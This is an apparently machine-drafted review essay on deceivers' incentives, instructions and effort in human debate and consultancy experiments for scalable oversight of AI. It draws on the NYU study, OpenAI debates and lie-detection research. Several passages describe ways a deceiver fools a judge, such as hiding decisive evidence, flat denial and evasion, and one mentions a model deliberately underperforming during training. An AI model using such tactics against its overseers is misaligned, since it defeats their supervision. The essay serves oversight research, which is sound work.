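# Incentives, stakes and effort of people assigned to deceive in debate and consultancy experiments

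## What debate and consultancy experiments measure, and why the deceiver's effort matters

Debate and consultancy are two protocols for testing whether a person who knows little about a question can get the true answer from advisers who know more. In debate, two informed people or AI systems argue before a less informed judge, one for the true answer and one for the false answer. In consultancy, the judge questions a single informed adviser, and the researchers assign that adviser the false answer half the time. In both protocols, the deceiver is the participant who argues for the false answer. The researchers know the right answer, so they can measure the judge's accuracy, which is the percentage of questions the judge answers correctly.

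Debate and consultancy are protocols from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot check. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score or rank a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. When those people cannot tell a true output from a convincing false one, this method rewards outputs for sounding true. To address this, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI agents each state an answer and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends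 Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport but can follow the argument once someone raises it. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues treat whether that is true in each setting as an empirical question.

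### People in place of machines

In the original debate proposal, both agents choose their own answers, which may be the same, so neither has to lie. For experiments, Irving and colleagues assigned one debater to be honest and the other to lie, partly because people may have an inclination to tell the truth that a machine would lack. If two human debaters could choose freely, both might be honest, and the judge would not be tested. To stand in for an adviser more intelligent than the judge, the researchers gave the debaters information the judge lacked. In one game, two people argue about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog before a judge who cannot see it, and each debater may reveal a single pixel. When the researchers played informally, they found it extremely difficult to lie.

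Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued for experiments with people in every role. Language models of the time could not hold a real argument, but much of the uncertainty concerned human judges, and people could play the machines' parts in the meantime. They asked whether the *winning* strategy for a given task and judge is an honest one. An experimenter who picked debaters at random might see honesty win and miss that more practised debaters would learn to lie successfully. So the experimenter has to get the debaters to play well before measuring the judge.

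### The New York University experiment

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt with human deceivers, and it also introduced consultancy as a baseline. Its questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The study used only hard questions, which most test readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and all got right with unlimited time. The texts were science fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters. Because the stories are invented, general knowledge hardly helps, and in 91% of debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Each session used the correct answer and the wrong answer that test readers had most often chosen as the best distractor.

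The debaters read the whole story, but the judge does not. The judge starts by stating a probability for each answer, and the two debaters write their first statements without seeing each other's. The judge, debater A and debater B then take turns until the judge decides to stop. A debater has 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 may be verbatim quotations from the story. The software highlights these quotations, so the judge knows they are real. Everything else a debater writes may be false. A consultancy runs in the same way, but with one consultant, who gets twice the space. The judge still sees both answers, and the consultant is randomly assigned one to defend.

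Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, twelve of them undergraduates from the university's debate team, with scores and leaderboards to motivate them. Between February and August 2023 they completed 154 debates and 96 consultancies with human advisers. (The researchers ran further sessions with GPT-4 as the adviser.)

| | Human debate | Human consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
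| Sessions with a deceiver | all | about half |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Deception rate | 16% | 40% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |

The deception rate is the share of sessions with a deceiver in which the judge chooses the false answer. Michael and colleagues report a rate of 40% for consultancy. Every debate has a deceiver, so the 16% rate for debate comes from subtracting judge accuracy from 100%. The ten-point gap in accuracy between debate and consultancy is narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.0487 in a model that allows for differences between judges). The researchers developed the consultancy baseline only in June, so the mix of participants also differed between the two conditions. The 40% figure is even less precise. If the 96 consultancies split evenly between honest and dishonest, it rests on about 48 dishonest sessions, and a simple 95% interval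 runs from roughly 26% to 54%.

Later results are mixed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites experiments with human and model judges in which accuracy was again lower under consultancy than under debate. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the New York University work and its successors, the speaker cautions that the human result covers only one domain and reports that tests on other tasks, without a hidden text, were disappointing. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for every debater and consultant and collected 507 human judgments across their experiments. Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Carro and colleagues still assigned the positions, so their results may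 also depend on whether the model given the false answer argued for it as well as it could.

### How a weak deceiver flatters the judge

An accuracy of 84% describes how a judge performed against a particular set of deceivers, but the people who want to use such results care about a different set. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might one day argue that an AI system trained through debate is safe to deploy inside a company. The argument requires both debaters to play close to their best strategies, because only then does winning imply being mostly honest. It fails if a model deliberately underperforms during training, for instance by never trying certain strong arguments so that training cannot reinforce them. A human deceiver who makes little effort creates the same kind of problem, because the judge's record then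 shows how often weak lies fail and is little evidence of how the judge would do against strong ones.

The effort shortfall is the difference between how hard a deceiver tried and how hard someone with a real interest in the lie would have tried. Other things equal, the shortfall makes judges seem more accurate than they would be against a deceiver with that interest.

Some evidence from AI models suggests that the deceiver's strength matters. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and became less accurate as a result. In debate, judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning. But both sides improved together, so this result gives no evidence that a judge is safe when only the deceiver improves. The consultancy trend is also weaker evidence than it appears because, as *Empirical Progress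 on Debate* points out, the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which made it unusually easy to exploit.

Michael and colleagues list the problem among their study's limitations. They write that dishonest strategies may exist that would defeat debate, but that their debaters may have failed to find them or may "give up too easily". The deceivers' mistakes would then explain part of the judges' high accuracy. They add that such mistakes are hard to find in a transcript, because a reader would have to invent a better lie, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater would have had an answer.

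### Three reasons a lie may fail

Two of the published transcripts illustrate the difficulty, though Michael and colleagues chose them because they were interesting, so they aren't evidence of how common it is. Both concern a story called "The Cool War", in which a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to some Cubans. The true answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats, and the false one is that he wants them to make trouble for the Americans. In both sessions the deceiver opened with almost the same words and relied on a line in which Pashkov says he favours disturbances near the United States.

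In the debate, the honest debater quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice taken from the Cubans in a stolen car. The deceiver spent the last speech copying out a different passage that the judge had asked for, and never answered the point about the invoice. The judge noticed the omission and finished at 99% for the true answer. The consultancy lasted eleven speeches. When the judge asked what evidence could support the other answer, the consultant mentioned that the Cubans were arrested, left out the planted invoice, and called the alternative a tough sell. The judge stopped at 60% for the false answer but suspected that the consultant was hiding something.

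So a usable lie existed, at least against a judge with no other source. It may have failed in the debate because the deceiver had stopped trying, because they wanted to win but did not see that the invoice was about to decide the session, or because there was no good answer to the invoice.

These possibilities call for different remedies and support different conclusions about the judge. If the deceiver did not try, better incentives or clearer instructions might produce a better lie next time, and the judge's success is weak evidence of an ability to detect lies. If the deceiver tried but lacked the skill, the remedy is practice or a different deceiver. Irving and Askell warn that experts in a subject may be good only at telling the truth about it, with no training in building a coherent misleading story. They also note that a judge in the photograph game can defeat an unpractised human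 liar by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. An AI system might have no trouble doing this, so a win by this method shows something about human liars but very little about debate.

The remaining possibility, that no good lie was available, covers two situations that experimenters should distinguish. In the first, the question has no plausible false answer, so honest debaters win for reasons unrelated to the judge. Irving and Askell require plausible false answers for this reason, and the experiments at New York University used the best distractor for the same purpose. In the second, the false answer may look plausible at first, but an opponent who has read the same story can refute every version of it. Debate is supposed to achieve this result, and it is the only explanation of a failed lie that supports trusting the protocol against a stronger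 deceiver.

An experimenter cannot tell from the verdict alone which explanation holds. A successful lie also does not prove that the liar worked hard. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate about theoretical computer science in which the judge sided with the lying debater after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never realised what had gone wrong.

Michael and colleagues collected some data that bear on the distinction. After each session, the debaters rated from 1 to 5 how good the story's evidence was for each side and how effectively each side had used it. A low rating for the available evidence suggests that the lie could not have worked. A low rating for its use could reflect either poor skill or low effort. The systematic error analysis covers only the sessions that judges got wrong. This is sensible for studying judges' failures, but it leaves out the deceivers'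 failures, which occurred in the much larger number of debates that judges got right.

### Low effort on the honest side

Honest debaters can also fall short, which lowers judges' accuracy instead of raising it. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had not presented important evidence when the judge needed it, and 21% had too little direct response to the other debater. Judges got only about 25 debates wrong, so 46% means around 11 debates. Still, with more diligent honest debaters, judges would presumably have decided some of these correctly, and their accuracy would have been higher than 84%.

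When both debaters make little effort, the honest debater's weak performance lowers the judge's accuracy and the deceiver's raises it, and you can't tell from the accuracy figure which effect is larger. The more worrying case is when only the deceiver falls short. Irving and Askell warn that a debater may be worse at lying "out of inclination or lack of practice", which would make the honest side's win misleading. This is plausible because the text supports the honest debater, who has nothing to feel uneasy about, while the deceiver has a harder job that some people dislike.

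In consultancy, a consultant is either honest or a deceiver, so the effects of low effort by each fall in separate sessions. A lazy deceiver raises accuracy in the dishonest half, and a lazy honest consultant lowers it in the other half. Reporting the halves separately at least lets an experimenter see where each effect would appear. Dishonest consultancy also gives a determined liar the most room to mislead, because no opponent can supply what the liar omits. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

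*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) objects that consultancy can come out artificially weak when the consultant must defend an answer it would not endorse, since a real adviser might be right far more than half the time. Michael and colleagues accept this and describe their baseline as a deliberate worst case. This objection is about how often the adviser argues for a falsehood, while the effort shortfall is about how well the adviser argues for it. Forcing an adviser to lie in half the sessions makes consultancy look worse than it might be in use, and half-hearted lying makes it look better, so the 74% figure for consultancy could be too low or too high.

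### A hypothesis with indirect support

Assigned deceivers plausibly try less hard than motivated liars, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect. The caveats from New York University and from Irving and Askell are judgements by people who had watched such sessions, not measurements. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs, which is consistent with the idea. However, it tested models on subjective questions with no true answer, a very different task from a student defending a false reading of a short story. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue one consistent position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared one, but they did not measure how much difference this precaution made.

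Some evidence suggests that the deceivers did try. The dishonest debaters at New York University often took so much longer over their speeches than the honest ones that the researchers withheld both speeches from the judge until both were ready. The extra time could reflect hard work or just a harder task, but it does not look like indifference. The dishonest consultants also fooled the judge in two sessions out of five.

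No debate experiment appears to have randomised what the deceivers stood to gain. Until one does, nobody can say whether there was an effort shortfall in the New York University sessions or how large it was.

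## What participants are told: assigned sides, role-play and permission to lie

Apart from pay, the instructions affect how hard a deceiver is likely to work. They determine whether the deceiver chose the false answer, whether they know it is false, how far they may go in defending it, and whether the judge expects a lie. Experimenters have handled these points quite differently.

Besides the New York University experiment, three studies with human deceivers are relevant. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to read long stories and argue for one of two answers to each question. Each argument was limited to 500 characters, plus up to three short quotations. Judges then had 90 seconds with the story and the arguments, and the arguments did not make them more accurate. Their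 *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of rebuttals and again found no benefit. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates they ran at OpenAI in 2019 about tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts.

| Study | Did deceivers know their answer was false? | What could they say? | What did judges know? |
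|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Researchers withheld the answer until after judging | One short argument with exact quotations | They saw an argument for each answer |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Not reported | A rebuttal of an existing argument | They saw arguments and rebuttals for both answers |
| Barnes and colleagues | Yes, on questions the debaters understood well | Short statements, with good faith about the rules | Exactly one debater was trying to be helpful and truthful |
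| Michael and colleagues | They had to infer it from the story | Anything, outside the verified quotations | One debater, or possibly the consultant, was defending a false answer |

### Who picks the side, and who knows it is false

In all four studies, the experimenters decided who would defend which answer. If the assignment is random, the most confident liars can't take all the deceptive roles. Assigning sides also makes every deliberate falsehood a sanctioned lie, meaning one that the experimenter has asked for or permitted.

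A writer assigned a false answer may believe it, in which case the argument is not a deliberate lie. The writers in the single-turn study learned which answers were correct only when they saw how the judges had voted. They had read the whole story, so most could presumably work out the correct answer, but some will have got it wrong. Michael and colleagues note that readers with unlimited time answered 89% of the hard questions in this collection correctly. If the writers read about as well, perhaps one false argument in ten came from someone who believed it. This is a rough guess, because those readers chose among four answers and the writers saw two, and the two groups worked on different selections of questions.

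A writer who believes the false answer has no reason to feel uneasy, so they may argue for it with conviction. But they can't deliberately hide the decisive evidence, because they don't know it is decisive. In the consultancy about the Russian spy Pashkov, the false answer survived largely because the consultant left out the planted invoice. A consultant who believed the false answer might have mentioned the invoice without realising that it undermined their case.

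It is even less clear what the writers in the two-turn study knew. They saw both answers and both original arguments, and were instructed to argue against option A in the first half of the questions and against option B in the second. Parrish and colleagues read a sample of the results and found that writers who had to defend a plainly wrong answer sometimes took facts out of context or lied. For other questions, such as those about the mood of a story, both answers were defensible to some extent.

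One of their examples falls in between. The question is about the main concern of an alien ship. The true answer is that it wants to deliver its human passengers unharmed to its masters, and the false answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The writer arguing for the true answer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The writer who had to rebut this called the argument deceptive and suggested that the masters were "likely bounty hunters from context clues". That suggestion could be a lie or a bad guess, and a reader can't tell which from the text.

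Researchers at New York University revealed the correct answer only after the judge had finished. The debaters then rated whether the official answer was correct. They called the question a toss-up in 10% of ratings and favoured the supposedly false answer in 3%. Some of the debaters assigned to deceive in those sessions may therefore have thought they were arguing fairly.

Barnes and colleagues reduced this problem by favouring physics questions that their debaters understood deeply and felt confident about. But while constructing dishonest arguments, they realised that some questions that had looked promising were underspecified and that there was a reasonable case for a different answer.

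An experimenter who wants to study deliberate deception can tell the deceiver which answer is false. Alternatively, the experimenter can ask each debater privately, before the session, which answer they believe, and then analyse deceivers who believed the false answer separately from those who didn't. Asking afterwards is less reliable, because people who have just seen the official answer may misremember what they believed.

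### How far the deceiver may go

Participants told to "argue for answer B" may not take this as permission to lie. They may act as a lawyer would, choosing favourable quotations and interpreting them generously, but never saying anything they know to be false. An AI system rewarded in training only for winning might not observe this limit, so a participant who observes it can be a weak substitute for such a system, however hard they try.

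The students at New York University seem to have gradually worked out how to use their freedom to lie. The researchers held regular feedback sessions about debates and consultancies that had gone wrong. Michael and colleagues record one of the lessons as being that when a judge asks a dishonest consultant for evidence for the other answer, the consultant can lie and say the story contains none. They add that appearing cooperative may be better, especially if the judge starts to wonder why anyone would have offered an answer with no support.

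Judges learned countermeasures too, such as asking the consultant to expand a quotation, or describing their own version of the opposing story and watching how the consultant tried to disprove it. A deceiver who had never thought of flat denial was a weaker opponent than one who had. If the experimenter lists the permitted tactics at the start, differences between deceivers will depend less on which discussions they attended.

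The same researchers gave GPT-4 mixed instructions. They told the model never to concede its answer, but also to support everything it stated with evidence and logical reasoning. They did not say that it could lie. A person reading these rules could reasonably conclude that inventing things was not allowed.

OpenAI's rules required deceivers to be honest about some things. One rule, cross-examination, let a debater question an earlier version of their opponent, to stop the opponent from changing the meaning of a claim halfway through. People can't be copied, so in one version the players went back to an earlier round if an answer seemed to have shifted, fixed the answer, and replayed the debate from there. A deceiver who was about to lose could have kept asking to go back so that the debate never finished. Barnes and colleagues relied on good faith to prevent this, which they considered acceptable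 because the problem came from using human players and not from the mechanism they wanted to test. This is reasonable, provided that players are told clearly which parts of the game require honesty.

### What the judge expects

OpenAI told its judges that both debaters were doing their best to persuade them, and that exactly one was trying to be helpful and make true claims. It also told them that a debater should lose if they found compelling evidence that the debater had lied or misled them, and that they could accept a claim as true if both debaters agreed on it.

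Under a rule like this, a single exposed lie can lose the debate, so the sensible strategy is to be evasive. In one exchange, the deceiver avoided a question about ice of uneven density by pretending not to understand it and asking a different question.

The rule also relied on the claim that both players were trying. If the players stopped before the last permitted round and no objection was still in dispute, the judge was to assume that there was no obvious objection to the remaining claims. If a deceiver lost interest and left true claims unchallenged, the judge would be right to accept them but would mistake the deceiver's lack of effort for a lack of obvious objections.

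Michael and colleagues dropped the strict penalty for lying because honest debaters make mistakes too, and a judge can't always tell whether someone has lied. They asked judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct. Judges still usually turned against a debater they caught in an obvious lie. In at least one session, the honest debater lied on purpose, believing it would help. Because the penalty for lying differs between studies, a deceiver who tells few outright lies may be responding sensibly to the judge rather than be reluctant to lie.

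Warned judges may also ignore the arguments. In the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues surveyed 91 judges about their strategies, and 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Even an excellent lie has no effect on such a judge, so a deceiver who realises this has little reason to write one.

*Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) reports that people in lie-detection studies usually judge about 60–65% of statements to be true, although half are typically lies. In their own experiment, Wright, Berry and Bird avoided drawing attention to the even split so that participants wouldn't adjust their answers to it. A consultancy judge who knows that half the consultants are lying starts out more suspicious than most people would be with a real adviser, so the judge's accuracy may not reflect how well someone who expected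 honest advice would do.

### Does permission change how people lie?

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether sanctioned lies are a good model of real ones. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) warned that lying at an experimenter's request may differ in kind from lying without permission. According to Wright and colleagues, Frank and Ekman argue that people whose lies the experimenter has approved do nothing wrong and risk no punishment, so they feel less guilt and fear. Those emotions normally produce visible signs, and a lie with fewer of these signs is harder to detect.

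If this argument is right, laboratory judges look worse than they would against real liars. The effort shortfall makes them look better. Permission to lie could cause both effects at once, so an experimenter can't assume which way the net result goes.

The evidence against Frank and Ekman's objection is suggestive but limited. In Feeley's *Exploring sanctioned and unsanctioned lies in interpersonal deception*, participants were randomly selected to tell the truth, a sanctioned lie or an unsanctioned lie, and were then interviewed. The three groups reported no differences in nervousness, involvement or impression management (the effort to control how one comes across), and their interviewers noticed no differences in behaviour. Impression management is the closest thing to a measure of effort in this group of studies, so the result is mildly reassuring. But it relies on self-reports, and the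 study may have missed a real difference.

Wright and colleagues cite Feeley as finding that judges were equally accurate with sanctioned and unsanctioned lies. Feeley's abstract, however, describes only what interviewers perceived, which is not quite the same as accuracy.

In *The behavioral correlates of sanctioned and unsanctioned deceptive communication* (1998), Feeley and deTurck interviewed people about how they had solved anagrams. Unsanctioned liars made fewer speech errors, hesitated less, looked less at the interviewer and referred less to other people than sanctioned liars did. The sanctioned liars were therefore less fluent, whereas Frank and Ekman's argument might suggest that permission to lie makes people more fluent. The unsanctioned liars may have tried harder to sound fluent, which would be slight evidence that sanctioned liars make less effort. Fluency could have other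 causes, though, and the study did not measure how persuasive the content of the lies was.

Wright and colleagues report that a meta-analysis by Sporer and Schwandt statistically combined 11 studies and found that permission to lie affected only smiling, which tended to increase when lies were unsanctioned. But in the abstract of *Moderators of nonverbal indicators of deception*, Sporer and Schwandt (2007) say that many of the relationships they examined varied with a list of factors that includes whether the lie was sanctioned. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, so the meta-analysis is weak support for the claim that permission makes almost no difference.

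Very few of the behaviours in these studies transfer directly to written argument. References to other people could still show up in text, but a judge who reads it can't see a smile or a glance, and a writer can delete a hesitation before anyone reads it. The medium also matters for spoken and filmed lies. Bond and DePaulo found in *Accuracy of Deception Judgements* (2006) that people judge lies they can hear more accurately than lies they can only see.

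Judges in lie-detection studies also decide whether a speaker seems honest, whereas debate judges compare claims with quotations and with an opponent's objections. Wright and colleagues put the average accuracy of lie-detection judges at about 54%, barely better than guessing, while debate judges at New York University were right 84% of the time. The loss of nervous behaviour therefore probably matters little in written debate. It matters more whether permission to lie makes people put less effort into the argument itself, which studies of behavioural cues hardly address.

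### Reluctance to lie

Deceivers might also hold back because many people dislike lying even when it pays, a reluctance economists have studied. Uri Gneezy's *Deception* (2005) describes a game in which one player knows which of two options would pay the other player more, and sends a message about it. In two versions, a successful lie earned the sender one extra dollar. When the lie cost the other player one dollar, 36% of senders lied, compared with 17% when it cost ten dollars.

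In *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond combined 90 experiments in which people reported something they had observed, such as a die roll, and were paid according to their report. Participants could usually have claimed the highest payment without anyone being able to prove they had lied, but on average they gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Abeler and his co-authors argue that the best explanation is that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

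An instruction to lie probably removes much of this reluctance. If everyone knows that the sides are random, defending a false answer doesn't reflect on a person's character. At New York University, participants did not learn each other's identities until they had completed their feedback forms, which should have protected reputations further. Misleading a judge also did little harm, since the judge lost a place on a leaderboard but received the same hourly pay.

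Some reluctance to lie could remain, however. Economists mostly measure whether people lie, but an assigned deceiver has already agreed to do that, so the concern in a debate experiment is how well they do it. The instruction makes it harder to refuse openly, but someone who finds lying unpleasant can still comply by making a weak case and letting it fail.

It also matters what the person being deceived knows and has agreed to. In Wright and colleagues' game, a card told each player whether to lie about an opinion, so the experimenter had sanctioned the lie but the other players had not. They were competing for a £50 prize for the most accurate judgments, and being fooled hurt their chances. Zloteanu, Krumhuber and Richardson (2021), in *Sitting in Judgment*, used videos of people inventing holiday stories to deceive a camera operator who did not know they were lying. In a debate experiment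 both the experimenter and the judge know about the lying, so deceivers should have less to feel guilty about than in either of these designs.

An experimenter could measure how much discomfort is left by asking participants, after a debate, the questions that Wright and colleagues asked their players, who rated their guilt, anxiety and mental effort from 1 to 5, once for lying and once for telling the truth. A stronger test would randomly tell some deceivers that they are playing an advocate for an answer and others that their job is to deceive the judge. If judges did equally well against both groups, the framing would probably not matter much. If they did worse against one group, future experiments should use that group's wording.

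### Letting people choose to lie

The most direct way to get unsanctioned lies is to give people an opportunity to lie. The deception researcher Timothy Levine and his colleagues did this with a trivia game for a cash prize. Each player has a partner who secretly works for the researchers. The experimenter leaves the answers within reach and goes out of the room, and the partner suggests looking at them. An interviewer later asks whether the player cheated. Players who cheated and deny it have chosen to lie, and they have a real reason to want to be believed.

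The experimenter gives up a lot of control for this realism. Wright and colleagues point out that people tell fewer lies when they have a choice, which makes statistical comparisons weaker. Suppose, for illustration, that one player in five cheats and then denies it. The researchers would need 500 players to collect 100 lies, whereas a consultancy experiment with assigned sides gets 100 dishonest sessions out of 200. The liars would also differ from the truth-tellers in ways that the experimenter did not choose, a problem that random assignment avoids. People may lie only when they feel confident, or about things that matter little to them, or where they have a well-rehearsed story.

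The design also raises ethical problems, because the researchers have to deceive players about the partner and tempt them into misconduct. They have to explain everything afterwards, and a player who has heard the explanation can't usefully play again. This makes the design a poor fit for experiments like the one at New York University, where the same small group took part repeatedly. Denying cheating is also a much simpler task than defending a false reading of a long story against an informed opponent, because the lie is short and about one's own behaviour.

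Wright and colleagues also question whether free choice is always more realistic. People outside the laboratory often lie because a job, a family role or something they said earlier leaves them little choice. In an experiment on how judges cope with committed liars, assigning the lie may be closer to the real situation than waiting for a volunteer.

### An adviser who picks the answer

*Open consultancy* lets an AI adviser choose which answer to defend. During training, the developer rewards the adviser according to the probability that the judge then gives to that answer. After training, the developer uses whichever answer the adviser picks.

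The proposal gives this choice to an adviser who might want to mislead, and relies on the reward to prevent it. Let *t* be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer when the adviser argues for it as well as possible, and let *f* be the corresponding probability for the false answer. An adviser that knows both numbers and maximises its reward will pick the true answer whenever *t* is greater than *f*, even if the difference is as small as 0.60 to 0.55.

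The proposal also argues that open consultancy can sometimes beat debate. Suppose the true answer is slightly more convincing on average, but judges' reactions to individual arguments vary widely and unpredictably. The outcome of a debate depends on two very noisy reactions, so the true answer wins only a little more than half the time. An adviser that chooses the answer that is more convincing on average picks the true one every time. This toy example assumes that an argument is equally convincing with or without an opposing argument, an assumption *Open consultancy* calls somewhat unrealistic.

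Two replies published with the proposal explain why experimenters might still assign sides. In one, a researcher who had run such experiments with advisers equally likely to argue for the right or wrong answer argues that if an adviser is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always agreeing, so the score doesn't show whether the judge can supervise anyone. Starting from equal odds makes it easier to see how much information a protocol adds. The researcher also notes that debate experiments could likewise let a debater choose the answer it expects to win with.

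The other reply disputes that *t* will be greater than *f*. A judge who hears only one side might accept a plausible argument that the square root of three is rational as readily as one that it is irrational. If the false answer is more convincing, an adviser who wants to mislead can argue for it every time, whereas random assignment puts the true answer forward in half the sessions. The proposer agrees that open consultancy will probably work less well than debate for very capable AI systems, and regards when this starts to matter as an empirical question.

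The New York University results suggest a more basic difficulty with human advisers, which is that most would have little reason to choose the false answer. Dishonest consultants persuaded the judge 40% of the time, and judges were right in 74% of all consultancies. If half the consultants were dishonest, honest ones must have persuaded the judge about 88% of the time. An adviser who knew these odds and wanted only to be believed would choose the true answer. Open consultancy would then avoid reluctant lying only because almost no one would lie, unless the experimenter also gave some advisers a reason to want the false answer to win.

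## Whether higher stakes make people lie better

An adviser who wants the false answer to win gains if the judge believes the lie and loses if the judge sees through it. Raising these stakes could make advisers lie more often, make them work harder at each lie, or change how often judges believe them, and evidence for one of these effects doesn't establish the others. For example, an adviser with more to gain may tell more lies without getting any better at lying, or may try so hard that they look nervous and give themselves away.

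Debate experiments assign some people the false answer, which largely fixes the number of lies. The main question is therefore whether higher stakes make these people work harder and make judges believe them more. Without a debate experiment that varied the stakes, the evidence has to come from lie-detection research and games with cash prizes.

### How often people lie

In an online card game, Zheng, Rozenkrantz and Sharot (2024), in *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, varied the stakes by a factor of 500. On each trial, the computer showed a player seven red and blue cards and picked one at random, and the player reported its colour. A player who reported blue won a point from an opponent who reported red, whatever the real colours were, so players could make the most money by reporting blue every time. Each point was worth £5 for 30 trials and £0.01 for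 another 30. Some players began with the high stakes and others with the low ones.

The 100 participants lied more when £5 was at stake (p = 0.002), but the increase seems to have been small. In a follow-up analysis, the coefficient for the stakes was 0.044, which would mean about four more lies per hundred trials if it is a plain difference in rates. Twenty-seven participants never lied at either level of stakes.

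This experiment measured how often people lied, not how well. A lie took one click, and players could not make it more convincing. The opponents' answers came from people who had played earlier, so players had nobody to persuade.

More than a quarter of these people passed up easy money rather than misreport a card, so a bonus of a few pounds might not make similar people keen to deceive in a debate experiment.

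The players also became slightly more suspicious of their opponents when the stakes were high, although the opponents lied equally often in both halves. Zheng and colleagues attribute part of this to people judging others by their own behaviour. In experiments like the one at New York University, where the same people debated and judged, higher stakes for deceivers might similarly make them warier as judges, which would change their accuracy even if the quality of the lies stayed the same.

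In *Lie to my face* (2021), Shuster, Inzelberg and colleagues introduced money only in the second stage of their experiment. Pairs of participants sat facing each other and took turns as speaker. The speaker heard one of two short Hebrew words through an earphone and could either repeat it or say the other one, and the listener judged whether this was a lie. Each participant spoke about 80 times for no reward and then about 80 times for points worth roughly six US cents each. A lie the listener believed earned six points and one the listener caught earned two, so a successful lie earned about 24 cents more.

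The 40 participants in the analysis lied on 47.6% of trials in the unpaid stage, which everyone did first, and 54.3% in the paid stage. In a regression, the increase was associated with the number of trials people had completed (p = 0.012), and the payments had no separate effect (p = 0.55). Listeners caught 50.4% of the lies in the unpaid stage and 46.8% in the paid stage, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.11). The researchers also paid listeners for correct judgments in the paid stage, so more careful listening could have hidden an improvement in lying.

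If an experimenter ran several months of unpaid debates and then added a bonus, any later improvement in lying might come from practice instead of the bonus, since deceivers can pick up tactics as they go, as those at New York University did. To separate the two effects, the experimenter has to assign different stakes at random during the same period.

### Why motivation might spoil a lie

Many psychologists have expected higher stakes to make liars easier to catch. Frank and Ekman's argument about guilt and fear, for instance, implies that liars with a lot to lose will show more signs of lying. Liars who try hard can also look stiff because they suppress every nervous movement.

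The psychologist Bella DePaulo and her colleagues developed this idea into the motivational impairment hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, motivation spoils a liar's non-verbal behaviour, so judges who can see or hear the liar detect the lie more easily. When judges have only a transcript, this disadvantage should disappear, and motivation may even help the liar, because people can control their words better than their faces.

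Hartwig and Bond (2014) review the early experiments in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*. In 1981, Krauss found that more motivated speakers were less able to convince observers. Two years later, DePaulo, Lanier and Davis found that judges detected motivated speakers' lies less often than unmotivated speakers' lies when they had only the words, and more often when they also had non-verbal cues, as the hypothesis predicts.

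Some critics of laboratory research say that lies told with nothing at stake reveal almost nothing about lies in police work, because the no-stakes lies produce too few noticeable signs.

### What the meta-analyses found

Bond and DePaulo tested the hypothesis in two ways. They first combined 20 studies that had varied the speaker's motivation directly, which gave 42 comparisons. Judges distinguished lies from truths slightly better when the speakers were motivated, by 0.17 standard deviations (95% interval 0.12 to 0.22). Bond and DePaulo treat 0.20 as a small effect. They put people's overall ability to detect lies at about 0.40, or four percentage points better than guessing, so by rough arithmetic 0.17 corresponds to less than two percentage points.

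They then compared all the studies with motivated speakers to all those without. This comparison uses much more data but is less reliable, because the two sets of studies may differ in other ways.

| | No special motivation | Motivated |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were correct | 53.4% | 53.9% |
| Speakers whom judges thought truthful, all media | 57.2% | 53.4% |
| Speakers whom judges thought truthful, silent video only | 54.4% | 46.8% |

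Accuracy was almost the same in both sets, but judges were less inclined to believe motivated speakers, whether or not they were lying. Bond and DePaulo think this happens because people expect liars to look tormented, and honest people can look tormented too if they're afraid nobody will believe them. When judges could only hear the speakers, motivation made no significant difference to how truthful the speakers seemed.

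These averages come mostly from judges who could see the speaker. About two-thirds of the groups of judges in the review watched video with sound, and very few read transcripts. Reading doesn't seem to make judges worse at detecting lies, since they did better with transcripts than with silent video, and about as well as with video that had sound. But they were less willing to believe a transcript than a video with sound.

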